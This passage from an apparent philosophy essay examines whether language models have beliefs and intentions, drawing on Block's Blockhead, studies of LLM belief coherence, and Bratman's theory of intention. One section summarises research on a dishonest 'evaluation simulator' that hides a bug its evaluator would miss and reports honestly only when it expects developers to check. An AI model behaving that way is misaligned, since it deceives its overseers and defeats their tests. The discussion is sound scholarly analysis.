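Probes for truth can have the same problem. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters, such as conspiracy theorists, who reject well-known facts. They tested whether eight existing probes would flag the characters' falsehoods or follow the characters' beliefs. Many of the probes failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character.

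We could test what the model itself accepts about the cup by giving it tasks in which Anna's view and the facts lead to different choices. It should order red paint if asked to match the cup, but predict that Anna will order blue. A model that used "blue" only to predict or describe Anna would be representing her belief, while one that ordered blue paint to match the cup would be relying on that belief.

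## Whether two systems that behave alike must believe alike

If one model orders red paint to match Anna's cup and another orders blue, we have good reason to say they believe different things about the cup's colour. Two systems that would do the same thing in every situation are a harder case. A strict behaviourist has to say they share all their beliefs, however different they are inside.

### People who never show pain

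In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) argued against behaviourism by imagining "super-spartans", who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to wince or scream. They will admit to being in agony, but only in a pleasant, even voice. After many generations they become "super-super-spartans", who pretend not to know what the word "pain" means. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, yet he behaves like someone who feels nothing.

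A behaviourist might object that the story makes no sense because nobody could ever tell whether the super-super-spartans were in pain. Putnam replied that we could look for evidence in their brains. Suppose scientists found that human brains give off waves, and that a simple code translates these waves into English sentences matching what people are thinking. If the same code translated the super-super-spartans' waves into complaints about pain, the best explanation would be that they were in pain.

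Putnam held that pain produces behaviour only in combination with a person's beliefs and desires. The same is true of belief, as we have seen, so a person can have a belief without its usual outward behaviour. Mara could believe that the shop shuts at six and, for reasons of her own, never let it show.

But the example is a weaker objection to the view that beliefs are dispositions in a wider sense. To hide her belief well, Mara would have to use it, for instance by making sure nobody saw her hurrying at half past five. She would still draw conclusions from it in private, and she would act on it if she no longer had a reason to hide it. It is easier to imagine a person having a pain than a belief regardless of what they are disposed to do.

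### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that a system could also have all the right behaviour without having a mind. Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He then gives the behaviourist the best definition he can, on which having thought or reason is having the *capacity* to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. A super-spartan who pretended to be stupid would still have this capacity, so this case doesn't refute the definition.

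Block's machine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* calls "Blockhead", works like this:

1. Programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
2. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence.
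3. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

If the judge asks when the corner shop shuts, the machine might find the reply "six" in its list of conversations. If the judge then asks whether a boy whose football practice ends at quarter past six could stop there afterwards, the machine will find a conversation that continues with "no". A programmer compared the two times when writing the list, and the machine only looks up the result.

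Block's argument runs as follows:

1. The machine could reply to anything as sensibly as a thinker would.
2. The machine has no thoughts.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for thought.
4. So whether a system thinks depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

Block supports premise 2 with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Once we learn this, we stop taking his moves as evidence that he is clever. Block thinks we should react to the machine in the same way, and says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He adds that it would be no more intelligent if its list had come into existence by accident, because its processing would be just as simple.

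The argument is about conversation, but Block thinks it extends to everything a person does. If our senses can register only finitely many different inputs in a given time, programmers could in principle list those too and use the list to control a robot.

### The size of the table

Suppose we wanted a table with an entry for every input that a small language model could receive. If the model has about 50,000 possible tokens and reads 2,048 of them, roughly 1,500 words, the number of inputs is

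50,000²⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 10⁹⁶⁰⁰,

because 50,000 is about 10 to the power 4.7, and 2,048 × 4.7 is roughly 9,600. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every atom held another universe of the same size, there would be 10¹⁶⁰ atoms, and we would need about 120 such levels to have one atom for each entry.

Most of these inputs are gibberish, but excluding them still leaves an enormous number. Block considers an objector who assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a conversation of 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows longer messages and gets more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries.

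The calculation also shows that a language model can't be a Blockhead. It has at most trillions of weights, so it can't store a separate reply for each input and has to use the same weights for a vast number of inputs. It may still have memorised some answers, and not being a lookup table doesn't show that it has beliefs.

Block says it doesn't matter that nobody could build the machine, because behaviourists were making a claim about what thought *is*, and an imaginary counterexample can refute a definition. We can also reject a definition without having a better one, as we could if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive. McDermott reports a reply from Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who say that Turing never meant to define thinking. If he meant only that whatever passes his test in the actual world thinks, a machine that couldn't exist in the actual world isn't a counterexample.

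Both points seem right, since they concern different claims. The size of the table doesn't answer the objection to the definition, but it means that nothing we meet will hold a long and sensible conversation by looking up complete replies. The size also gives us a reason to be less sure of premise 2, because the comparison with a toaster encourages us to picture something small and simple, and few of us have reliable intuitions about an object that would not fit in the universe.

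### Does the table really lack a mind?

Block reports Dennett's suggestion that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each further step multiplies the resources required. By this standard Blockhead would not count as intelligent, because on the objector's figures each extra sentence makes its table 10¹⁵ times larger. Block answers that this suggestion concedes his point, because it places a condition on how a system produces its replies. He adds that human brains might only postpone such an explosion long enough to get through a normal life.

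Dennett had good reason to want a condition like this. We could predict what Blockhead would say by supposing that Aunt Bertha had certain beliefs and desires. If belief required only that such predictions succeed, Blockhead would have Aunt Bertha's beliefs.

McDermott defends the idea that the table itself could have beliefs. He imagines that psychologists eventually write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. An automatic procedure could then turn this program into a table, much as a programmer can replace a multiplication with a list of stored products. McDermott thinks that if we would say the original program had beliefs, we should say the same of the table, which is only an "optimized" version of it. No team of writers would have to think of the replies, so we couldn't attribute them to somebody else's intelligence.

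This weakens the comparison with Jones, but it doesn't show that the table has beliefs. A procedure can preserve every answer and still remove the process that made the original a thinker. Someone who thinks reasoning requires a certain kind of process will say this happened here.

A functionalist can say more specifically what Blockhead lacks. Blockhead keeps track of a conversation. If the judge mentions that the shop now shuts at seven, the machine then uses only conversations that begin with this remark, so all its later replies can fit the new time. But it has no state about the shop that combines with another state about football to produce a conclusion. McDermott notes that the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson use the machine only against a functionalism based solely on inputs and outputs. Functionalists who require inner states to interact can agree that Blockhead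 has no beliefs. But they should be careful about how separate they require those states to be, since the network that Ramsey and colleagues trained on sixteen sentences had no separate state for each fact either.

Dispositionalists who count thoughts and feelings as well as behaviour can also agree with Block. Mara can draw a conclusion without being asked, and feel surprised without saying so. Blockhead does nothing between messages, and when it types "I'm surprised" it has only found those words on its list. So it lacks many of the dispositions in the stereotype for her belief. This reply needs to explain how drawing a conclusion differs from looking one up. The explanation will have to mention what happens inside the system, though it needn't require any particular architecture.

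*Behaviorism and psychologism* defends a stricter behaviourism, arguing that Blockhead is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing. One possible difference in behaviour is that Blockhead has nothing to say once its hour is up. Block replies that people couldn't pass a test lasting five hundred years. He adds that a behaviourist can't appeal to how long a person could go on with unlimited memory and no fatigue, because this idealisation already distinguishes memory from the mechanisms that understand language, and a behaviourist isn't entitled to that distinction.

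### Aliens with different insides

Schwitzgebel's aliens may seem to support the opposite conclusion. They behave as we do and have almost the same experiences, but a very different architecture produces both. When one of them learns that her daughter is at school, she goes there to find her and is surprised if the girl turns up at home. Schwitzgebel counts her as a believer.

Block could agree with Schwitzgebel about the aliens, since he takes the same view of his own Martians. He concludes only that some ways of producing behaviour don't amount to thinking. Unlike Blockhead, which matches us only in behaviour, the aliens also match us in experience and thought, so one can consistently accept Schwitzgebel's view of the aliens and Block's view of the machine.

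Representationalists can accept the aliens as believers too, provided the aliens have inner representations in some format. The hard case for representationalists is an alien who has our whole pattern of thought, feeling and action but no representation that her daughter is at school. They could say that she lacks the belief, or doubt that such an alien is possible. The second answer is easier to accept, but they would need a theory of how anything could produce that pattern to support it.

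### Having beliefs at all, and having these beliefs

Even if Block is right that Blockhead's inner workings prevent it from having beliefs, it doesn't follow that a particular item inside Mara makes it true that she believes the shop shuts at six. A system might need the right kind of inner organisation to have any beliefs, while its overall pattern of dispositions determines which beliefs it has. Similarly, a contract may need a signature to be binding, but the signature doesn't determine what the contract requires.

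On this view, Mara and one of Schwitzgebel's aliens would both meet the condition. If they had all the same dispositions and lived in the same surroundings, they would have the same beliefs, whatever their brains stored. The surroundings matter because Oscar and his twin behave alike but have beliefs about different liquids. Blockhead does not meet the condition, so it is not a counterexample.

To refute this view, a representationalist would need two systems that clearly think and have all the same dispositions, but differ in a belief because they store different things. Pautz's early human, whose belief box changes while their dispositions stay the same, is close to such a case. If we agree with Pautz that the person's belief about the colours hasn't changed, the case supports the view that dispositions determine which beliefs a thinker has.

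### Two agents with the same answers in training

Systems can also behave alike only for as long as anyone is checking. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train an AI system to report what it believes, even about matters its developers can't check. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. In symbols, if Y is the fact in question, the answer y is honest when

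P(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the system observes)

for every other possible answer y′, where P is the system's own probability. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives whichever answer its evaluator would consider most probable.

Their example is a system that judges whether computer code is correct. During training, an engineer checks the answers and is always right, so answering honestly and simulating the engineer earn the same reward. Later, the system sees a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the system gives a probability of 0.9 that there is a bug and the engineer would give 0.2, an honest system would answer that the code is faulty, while one simulating the engineer would answer that it is fine.

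Friedl and colleagues prove that training can't guarantee honesty if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method selects agents only by how well they do in training. Such a method may produce the simulator instead of an honest agent. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and it doesn't cover methods that also select agents on other grounds, such as what researchers find inside them. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, then under some further technical assumptions every fully capable agent will be a simulator.

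Unlike Mara and the alien, these agents have different dispositions from the start. Friedl and colleagues define an agent by what it would do in every possible condition, not just in training, and their proof relies on a condition in which the two agents would answer differently. A dispositionalist can therefore say that the agents differ before anyone gives them the faulty program, just as a glass is more fragile than a plastic cup before either is dropped. The theorem limits what developers can learn from answers in training, and it would hold on any of the main theories of belief.

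The agents needn't differ in what they believe about the code, either. Both may assign a probability of 0.9 to its having a bug, with only the honest one reporting it. If they also had other work to do, the simulator might reveal its belief by refusing to run the program on a computer it needed for that work.

Testing such systems in conditions that training left out can expose some simulators but not others. Smith and colleagues recommend changing a model's prompt to create closely related situations and seeing how its actions change. Developers could plant a bug that they knew about and the engineer didn't. A simulator that expected the engineer to mark its answer would say that the code was fine, and the developers would catch it. But if it realised that the developers would mark the answer, it would report the bug, just as an honest agent would. The developers would still not know what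 it would say about a bug that none of them could find.

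## How well one inferred belief predicts what a language model does

Developers can't test a model in every situation, so they have to predict what it would do from what it has already done. One way is to infer what it believes and predict from that. Goldstein and Lederman hold that a system has beliefs if such predictions succeed well enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, published by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder in September 2026, reports how well they succeed, using a test that doesn't require looking inside any model. Smolin and Wilder asked a language model sixteen questions about the same patient. If the model has a degree of belief about whether the patient is ill, we should be able to estimate it from some of the answers and use the estimate to predict the others.

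### A hidden degree of belief

Let z be the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the patient has kidney disease. Nobody observes z directly. For each yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β·logit(z), with β > 0.

Here a = 1 means the model's answer is yes, and the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each decision has its own α and β. If α is 2.2 and β is 2, the model recommends screening with probability 0.1 when z is 0.1, 0.5 when z is 0.25, and 0.9 when z is 0.5. A larger β with the same midpoint would make the switch from no to yes more abrupt.

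If β were negative, the model would be less likely to recommend screening when it was more confident that the patient was ill. A number that worked this way could still predict the model's answers, but it would be odd to call it a belief that the patient was ill unless we also supposed that the model wanted to leave sick people untreated. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so they assume something about what the model wants as well as what it believes.

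The test also needs some restriction on how z leads to answers, because without one any set of answers would pass. Suppose a model answers four questions with no, yes, yes and no. If we write no as 0 and yes as 1, the answers become 0110, which we can turn into the binary fraction 0.0110, or 0.375. If the rule for each question can be "say yes if the matching binary digit of z is 1", then a z of 0.375 fits all four answers. A z chosen this way would fit just as well if the model had tossed a coin each time, because it only records what the model said. Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with flexible maps from activations to algorithms.

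Smolin and Wilder assume that when a prompt asks for a probability, the model's answers scatter around z itself. This assumption gives z a scale, because from the decisions alone we could tell that the model was more confident about one patient than another, but not that its confidence was 0.3.

### Three ways to ask for the same choice

The researchers used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model judged from details such as age and smoking whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf and vote that person out. In the third, it predicted which of two versions of a social science survey would produce the higher average response.

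Three of the sixteen prompts for each case asked how likely something was, and one asked for a plain decision. The other twelve gave the model a rule for deciding, in three wordings at four levels of caution. For a patient who may have kidney disease, one matched set was:

1. Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent.
2. Accept or decline a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.
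3. Decide whether to screen, given that missing a real case is twice as costly as screening a healthy patient.

Let p be the probability of disease. The bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, so it is worth taking when p is more than 1/3. In the third prompt, the expected loss is 2p without screening and 1 − p with it, so screening is better when 2p > 1 − p, which again means when p is more than 1/3. A model should say yes to all three prompts if it puts p at 0.4, and no to all three if it puts p at 0.25. The other sets used ratios of 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

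These prompts specify what the model should value, which reduces the difficulty in the umbrella example, where we couldn't separate belief from preference by looking at the choice alone. Some difficulty remains, because a model might ignore the stated values or, like some people, dislike betting.

### Strong models and weak ones

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each prompt from most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they estimated z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. They scored the predictions by concordance and R². Concordance is the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions rank correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions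 account for.

They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and R² was between 60 and 90 per cent. Less capable models scored much lower. A higher z made them more likely to say yes, but the effect was weak and unreliable. The most capable models came closer to changing their answer at a fixed value of z.

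Neither a second hidden number nor more flexible curves noticeably improved the predictions. If a model's statements came from one belief and its decisions from another, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest of people like Juliet, we might expect a second number to help.

A harder test is whether what we learn from some kinds of prompt carries over to others. For this, the researchers used one formula for all three wordings:

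logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β·[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where τ is the threshold that the prompt implies, such as 1/3 in the example above. The values of α and β are now the same for every wording, so the only things that matter are the model's belief and the threshold. Smolin and Wilder estimated them from two wordings and predicted answers to the third, or from two domains and predicted answers in the third, or changed both at once. For the strongest models, concordance was close to 1 even then, and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For the weaker models, accuracy fell considerably. This is the most impressive result in the study, because correlations between particular medical prompts would give us little reason to expect success with votes in Werewolf.

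Asking sixteen questions may be unnecessary. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. The researchers measured performance as concordance minus 0.5. For instance, if those answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93 per cent.

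Weaker models often failed to apply the threshold they were given. They tended to accept a bet only at a higher z than the one at which they answered yes to an equivalent prompt about costs, while GPT-5.6 Terra showed little of this difference. A weak model might give an event a probability of 60 per cent and then decline the two-to-one bet, although at that probability the bet is worth 0.8 points on average. Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that such a model has no belief about the event. If it accepts the same bet on events that it considers more likely, its stated probabilities and its bets may still reflect the same degree of belief on different scales.

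### Evidence that models are incoherent

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached less favourable conclusions in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash how likely certain future events were, then showed each model the odds on a prediction market and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event a 60 per cent chance should bet on it if the market gives 40, and against it if the market gives 80. The models bet on the side their own estimates favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.

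The models evidently had some consistent way of betting, though it didn't follow their stated estimates. When Pal and colleagues changed what the models were supposed to maximise, the models' bets still went in largely the same directions as before. The models may have been influenced by the market's odds, which they hadn't seen when they gave their estimates. A model that usually backed the market's favourite would bet consistently but often against its own estimates.

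Pal and colleagues also showed the models some of a patient's measurements, asked how likely diabetes was, then revealed the rest and asked again. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less well than the first.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks. In one conversation each model gave the probability that a patient was ill, and in another it decided whether to diagnose the patient. If a model gives a hundred patients a probability of 0.3 but diagnoses only forty of them, and those forty turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions must reflect something about the patients that the stated probability leaves out. Yamin and colleagues found such extra information in all sixteen combinations of model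 and task, though usually only a little for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 per cent on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15 per cent for Llama-4 Scout.

They also tested whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. If a model gives a 0.4 chance that a patient smokes, a 0.5 chance that he is ill if he does, and a 0.1 chance that he is ill if he doesn't, it should put the overall chance of illness at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. The models' answers were often far from the figure their other answers implied, and models that did well on the tests of decisions didn't necessarily do well on this one.

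Language models can perform better when they break the rules of probability. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for models to take in new evidence. Some changed a model's beliefs almost exactly as the rules require, given the model's other probabilities. Others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and these often led to better performance. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities don't match the world. If a model is badly wrong about how often a symptom accompanies a disease, reasoning perfectly from that error will give it the wrong answer about the patient.

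These findings conflict less than they seem to. Smolin and Wilder ask whether one degree of belief predicts many answers, which it can do even if the answers break the rules of probability. People break those rules too, and we still predict their actions from their beliefs. Yamin and colleagues' result is also compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, since a stated probability can measure a belief well but imperfectly. When Smolin and Wilder repeated Yamin and colleagues' test with z instead of a single stated probability, the capable models' decisions contained little information beyond z.

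The betting results are harder to reconcile. Most of the models that Pal and colleagues tested are older or smaller than the strongest ones in Smolin and Wilder's study, but they also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model for its time. No model appears in both studies, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the tasks. The task probably matters, because *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions to accept or decline contracts were roughly rational given the chances of success they had stated. Newer models still aren't coherent in every respect. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two things together as more likely than one of them alone when tested in English, but it reversed the expected order in 29 per cent of comparisons between doses.

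### Whose belief is it?

Smolin and Wilder's main experiment compares answers to separate prompts. If an answer in one conversation predicts an answer in another, that is a reason to attribute the belief to something the conversations share, such as the trained model. But a model also reasons before it answers, and that reasoning may differ each time.

To find out how much this matters, the researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of thirty cases per domain. They then continued each piece five times, asking for a probability each time. The weights and the facts of the case stayed the same. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different pieces, and about half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece came before. In a second experiment with all sixteen prompts,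 answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, but they usually predicted other answers that followed the same piece better.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also found that the probabilities models gave in separate conversations often broke the rules of probability, while stronger models' probabilities within a single dialogue were mostly coherent.

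This supports the view that at least some beliefs belong to a conversation, or to what Chalmers calls a "thread". Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out his reasons for not attributing them to the trained model in *Where is the Mind?*. The model is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. The hardware isn't a better choice, because servers in New York, Texas and California may handle successive messages in one conversation, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.

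Chalmers would say that the same thread continues when a company switches models in the middle of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because a model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed, and a different model can't use them. The new model has to reread the transcript and compute its own. Beckmann and Butlin think this replaces any belief-like states the first model had, so they prefer to assign beliefs to one model running in one conversation.

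Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the view that beliefs belong to a persona, a stable character that a model adopts, such as the helpful assistant. This could explain why a model's apparent beliefs sometimes change abruptly during a conversation. One study they cite found some evidence for this view inside models, where a direction separating true claims from false ones depended on the persona. In their own experiment, a long conversation had led Qwen3 32B to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine". When they moved the activations stored from its earlier replies towards the usual assistant, it called itself a language model in all ten trials.

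If a persona were one believer across all its conversations, it could end up believing both p and not-p after two users told it conflicting news. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person believing different things at different times. The comparison helps, but a person can usually remember what she used to believe, while the persona in one conversation has no access to what it was told in the other.

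Smolin and Wilder's results don't show whether the belief belongs to the trained model or to a persona, because their prompts didn't vary the persona. To test this, researchers could give a model the same sixteen prompts as the usual assistant and again after training has changed its persona, then check whether the first set of answers predicts the second. Telling the model to play a character would be a weaker test, since Beckmann and Butlin report evidence that ordinary role-play leaves a model's representations of truth largely intact.

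We may not have to attribute all of a model's beliefs to the same thing. What the model learned in training about the capital of France is present at the start of every conversation, while what a user has said about the corner shop is present in only one. The branching experiment also fits the distinction between lasting beliefs and momentary judgments. Mara might have no settled view on whether a neighbour is ill, and reach different conclusions on different days depending on what came to mind first. Similarly, the trained model may have only a loose tendency to consider a patient ill, while a more definite judgment forms in each conversation.

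### What a representationalist can accept

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Representationalists can point out that the researchers calculated z from the model's answers. It may describe those answers well even if nothing inside the model stands for the probability that the patient is ill, just as nothing in Dennett's chess program stood for getting the queen out early.

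They can also explain why the answers fit together in another way. If two good doctors who had never met read the same 500 files, we could use one doctor's stated probabilities to predict the other's decisions about screening, because both would respond to the patients' ages and medical histories. No single inner state would produce both sets of answers. A language model might likewise have one mechanism for stating probabilities and another for judging bets, each responding sensibly to the facts. This would help explain why more capable models are more predictable, since two mechanisms that are usually right will usually agree.

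The example of the two doctors doesn't explain the branching experiment, in which the facts stay the same but answers that follow the same reasoning are more alike than answers that don't. Representationalists can easily explain this result. The reasoning is a written text that the model uses for all the answers that follow it, so it is about as explicit as a representation can be.

Representationalists may also doubt that the bets show what guides a model's actions. Herrmann and Levinstein argued that betting can't reveal a language model's beliefs the way it reveals a person's, because the model can't receive the winnings and may not want them. Smolin and Wilder only asked models whether they would recommend a bet for points. A good answer shows that a model can work out what someone with a certain degree of belief should do, but a person can do that for a belief she doesn't share. Such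 tests also wouldn't expose a capable model that misreported its beliefs and chose its other answers to match. Yamin and colleagues make this point about their own tests, and say that passing them is closer to failing to refute a reported belief than to proving that the model holds it.

Representationalists can use these results to guide a search for beliefs inside the model. If a model has an inner state that is its degree of belief about a patient, some quantity in its activations should rise and fall with z from case to case. Raising that quantity for one patient should raise the stated probability and also make the model more willing to recommend screening and to accept the bet. If only the stated probability changed, the researchers would have found part of the mechanism for reporting probabilities, not the belief itself. If a thorough search found no quantity that moved all the answers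 together, representationalists would have to say that the model had no degree of belief about the patient, however well an inferred degree of belief predicted its answers.

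## Whether an intention can be found inside a system

If researchers found a quantity in a model's activations that was its degree of belief that a patient is ill, they still wouldn't know what the model was trying to do about it. An intention is a further attitude, and it isn't obvious what it adds to a person's beliefs and desires.

At five o'clock Mara wants milk, and she also wants to see the end of a film that finishes at half past six. Since she believes that the shop shuts at six, she knows she can't do both. She may go on wanting both, but at some point she decides to go to the shop. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues against philosophers who think that an intention like this is only a combination of desires and beliefs. People are planners, and they often settle what they will do before the time comes. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans that are still incomplete.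 On this account, Mara's intention affects her thinking in ways that her desire for milk did not:

1. It settles a question. She stops weighing the milk against the film unless something new comes up.
2. It prompts her to work out the means. She has to decide when to leave and whether to walk or cycle.
3. It rules out plans that don't fit. If a friend suggests a long phone call at half past five, she proposes seven instead. She could sensibly *want* both the call and the milk, but she couldn't sensibly intend both.

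### Two pilots who expect the same deaths

Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, examines a well-known example of Bratman's about two bomber pilots fighting the same enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrify the population and so weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also kill the children in the school next door. He has worried about this a good deal but decided that destroying the plant is worth it. Both pilots expect the same deaths. Bratman says that only Terror Bomber intends them, as a means to victory, while for Strategic Bomber they are a side effect.

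Some moral philosophers think this difference could make one raid permissible and the other not. A longer extract in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* shows that Bratman is mainly interested in the psychology. The difference lies in what each pilot would do if the facts changed, even though a film of the two raids might show no difference.

Suppose the school closes for a holiday. Terror Bomber has to postpone the raid or find another target, whereas Strategic Bomber can fly as planned and be glad that the school is empty. If the enemy moves the munitions, only Strategic Bomber has to think again. They would also plan differently. Terror Bomber needs to know when lessons start. If someone proposes dropping leaflets to warn people away, he has to reject the idea because it would spoil his plan, but Strategic Bomber has no such reason. If the bombs destroy the plant but miss the school,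 only Terror Bomber has failed.

Di Nucci asks what the pilots believe about how to win. Each may or may not believe that killing the children would weaken the enemy, and may or may not believe that destroying the plant would. This gives sixteen combinations. Terror Bomber would be irrational if he didn't believe that killing the children would work, and Strategic Bomber if he didn't believe that destroying the plant would, which leaves four. The pilots have the same beliefs in only one of these, where both believe that either method would work. They also have the same goal, so where does the difference in intention come from?

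Bratman can answer that the pilots have settled on different plans, since he denies that an intention consists only of beliefs and desires. Someone who thinks it does can reply that the pilots must differ in some other desire, such as a wish not to aim at children.

Di Nucci points out that if the pilots have different beliefs, Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school had he thought doing so would work. That may lower our opinion of him, but it doesn't show that he intends the deaths now. To find out what he intends, we should keep his goal and his views about strategy fixed and change such things as whether the school is full. If we also change his views about strategy, we learn only what he might come to intend.

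The word "intend" isn't a perfect guide to a person's plans either. Bratman doesn't deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children *intentionally*, even though he doesn't intend their deaths. Kalis (2019), in *No Intentions in the Brain*, cites an experiment on how people describe side effects. Participants said that a man whose action harmed the environment had intended the harm, but when the side effect was good, they didn't say he had intended to help. They seem to have used the word partly to blame the man who did harm.

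A dispositionalist can say that intending the deaths is nothing more than being ready to adjust one's plans in these ways. A representationalist will say that Terror Bomber has a stored plan that includes the deaths as a step, and that this plan explains the adjustments. Neuroscientists have tried to find such plans in the brain.

### Adding or subtracting

Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, scanned eight people while they repeated a simple task:

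1. The word "select" appeared, and the person silently chose to add or to subtract.
2. The person waited for between 2.7 and 10.8 seconds.
3. Two numbers appeared, such as 52 and 17, and the person did the chosen sum.
4. Two seconds later, four possible answers appeared in random positions. One was right for addition (69), one was right for subtraction (35), and two were wrong. The person pressed a button to choose one.

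Nobody could know in advance where their answer would appear, so brain activity during the wait could not reflect preparation to move a particular finger.

The researchers looked at small regions of the brain one at a time. For each block of 32 trials, they estimated a region's typical pattern of activity while the person was waiting to add and while the person was waiting to subtract. They trained a classifier, which works much like a probe, on seven blocks and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each block had served once as the test. Accuracy was highest in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, where it reached 71 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The overall level of activity there was about the same for both tasks, so the information about which task the person intended to do lay in the pattern of activity.

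The 71 per cent figure applies to patterns that each combined about sixteen choices, not to individual choices, and the classifier had only two options to choose between. Once the numbers appeared, the classifier could no longer identify the task from this region, but it could from another region further back. The scans therefore gave no evidence of a single state that lasted from the decision until the sum was done.

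The classifier also depended on later behaviour, because Haynes and colleagues labelled each person's intention according to the button they pressed. Without the button presses, they could not have known which patterns went with adding. If someone chose to add and then switched to subtracting when the numbers appeared, the label for that wait was wrong. People picked a wrong answer only about 5 per cent of the time, so they were evidently doing the sums, but this doesn't rule out changes of mind.

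The experiment also did not test for the features that Bratman thinks set intentions apart. Someone who was only rehearsing how to add, or who expected an instruction to add, might have shown the same pattern.

### Does the same intention look the same twice?

Later studies decoded choices even earlier. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011) followed up a finding that brain activity can reveal the outcome of a free choice several seconds before the person is aware of it. On Bratman's account, an intention settles what to do, so this early activity need not be an intention. These people may have had only a leaning that made one choice more likely.

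A harder question is whether an intention has the same pattern of brain activity in different situations. In *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* (2023), Uithol, Görgen and colleagues showed people a photograph of a breakfast table or a supermarket, with a sentence below it that gave them a reason either to open something or to put it down. In one case, they had to imagine that they had just poured themselves some milk and closed the carton, so it made sense to put it down. They then waited six seconds before indicating their choice.

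For the 26 people in the final analysis, a classifier trained and tested on the same setting and the same reason was right 54 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on the brain region. It still did better than chance when the reason changed between training and testing. When the setting changed between breakfast and supermarket, accuracy fell to 50 to 52 per cent, no better than guessing.

The researchers suggest that each intention may have a common core that the scanner can't pick up, or that there may be no such core. Their statistical measure gave only weak to moderate support to the second explanation. In one region, the parietal cortex, accuracy was 53.2 per cent when both the setting and the reason changed, which was borderline significant. Because accuracy was only 6 points above chance to begin with, it is hard to show that the effect has disappeared.

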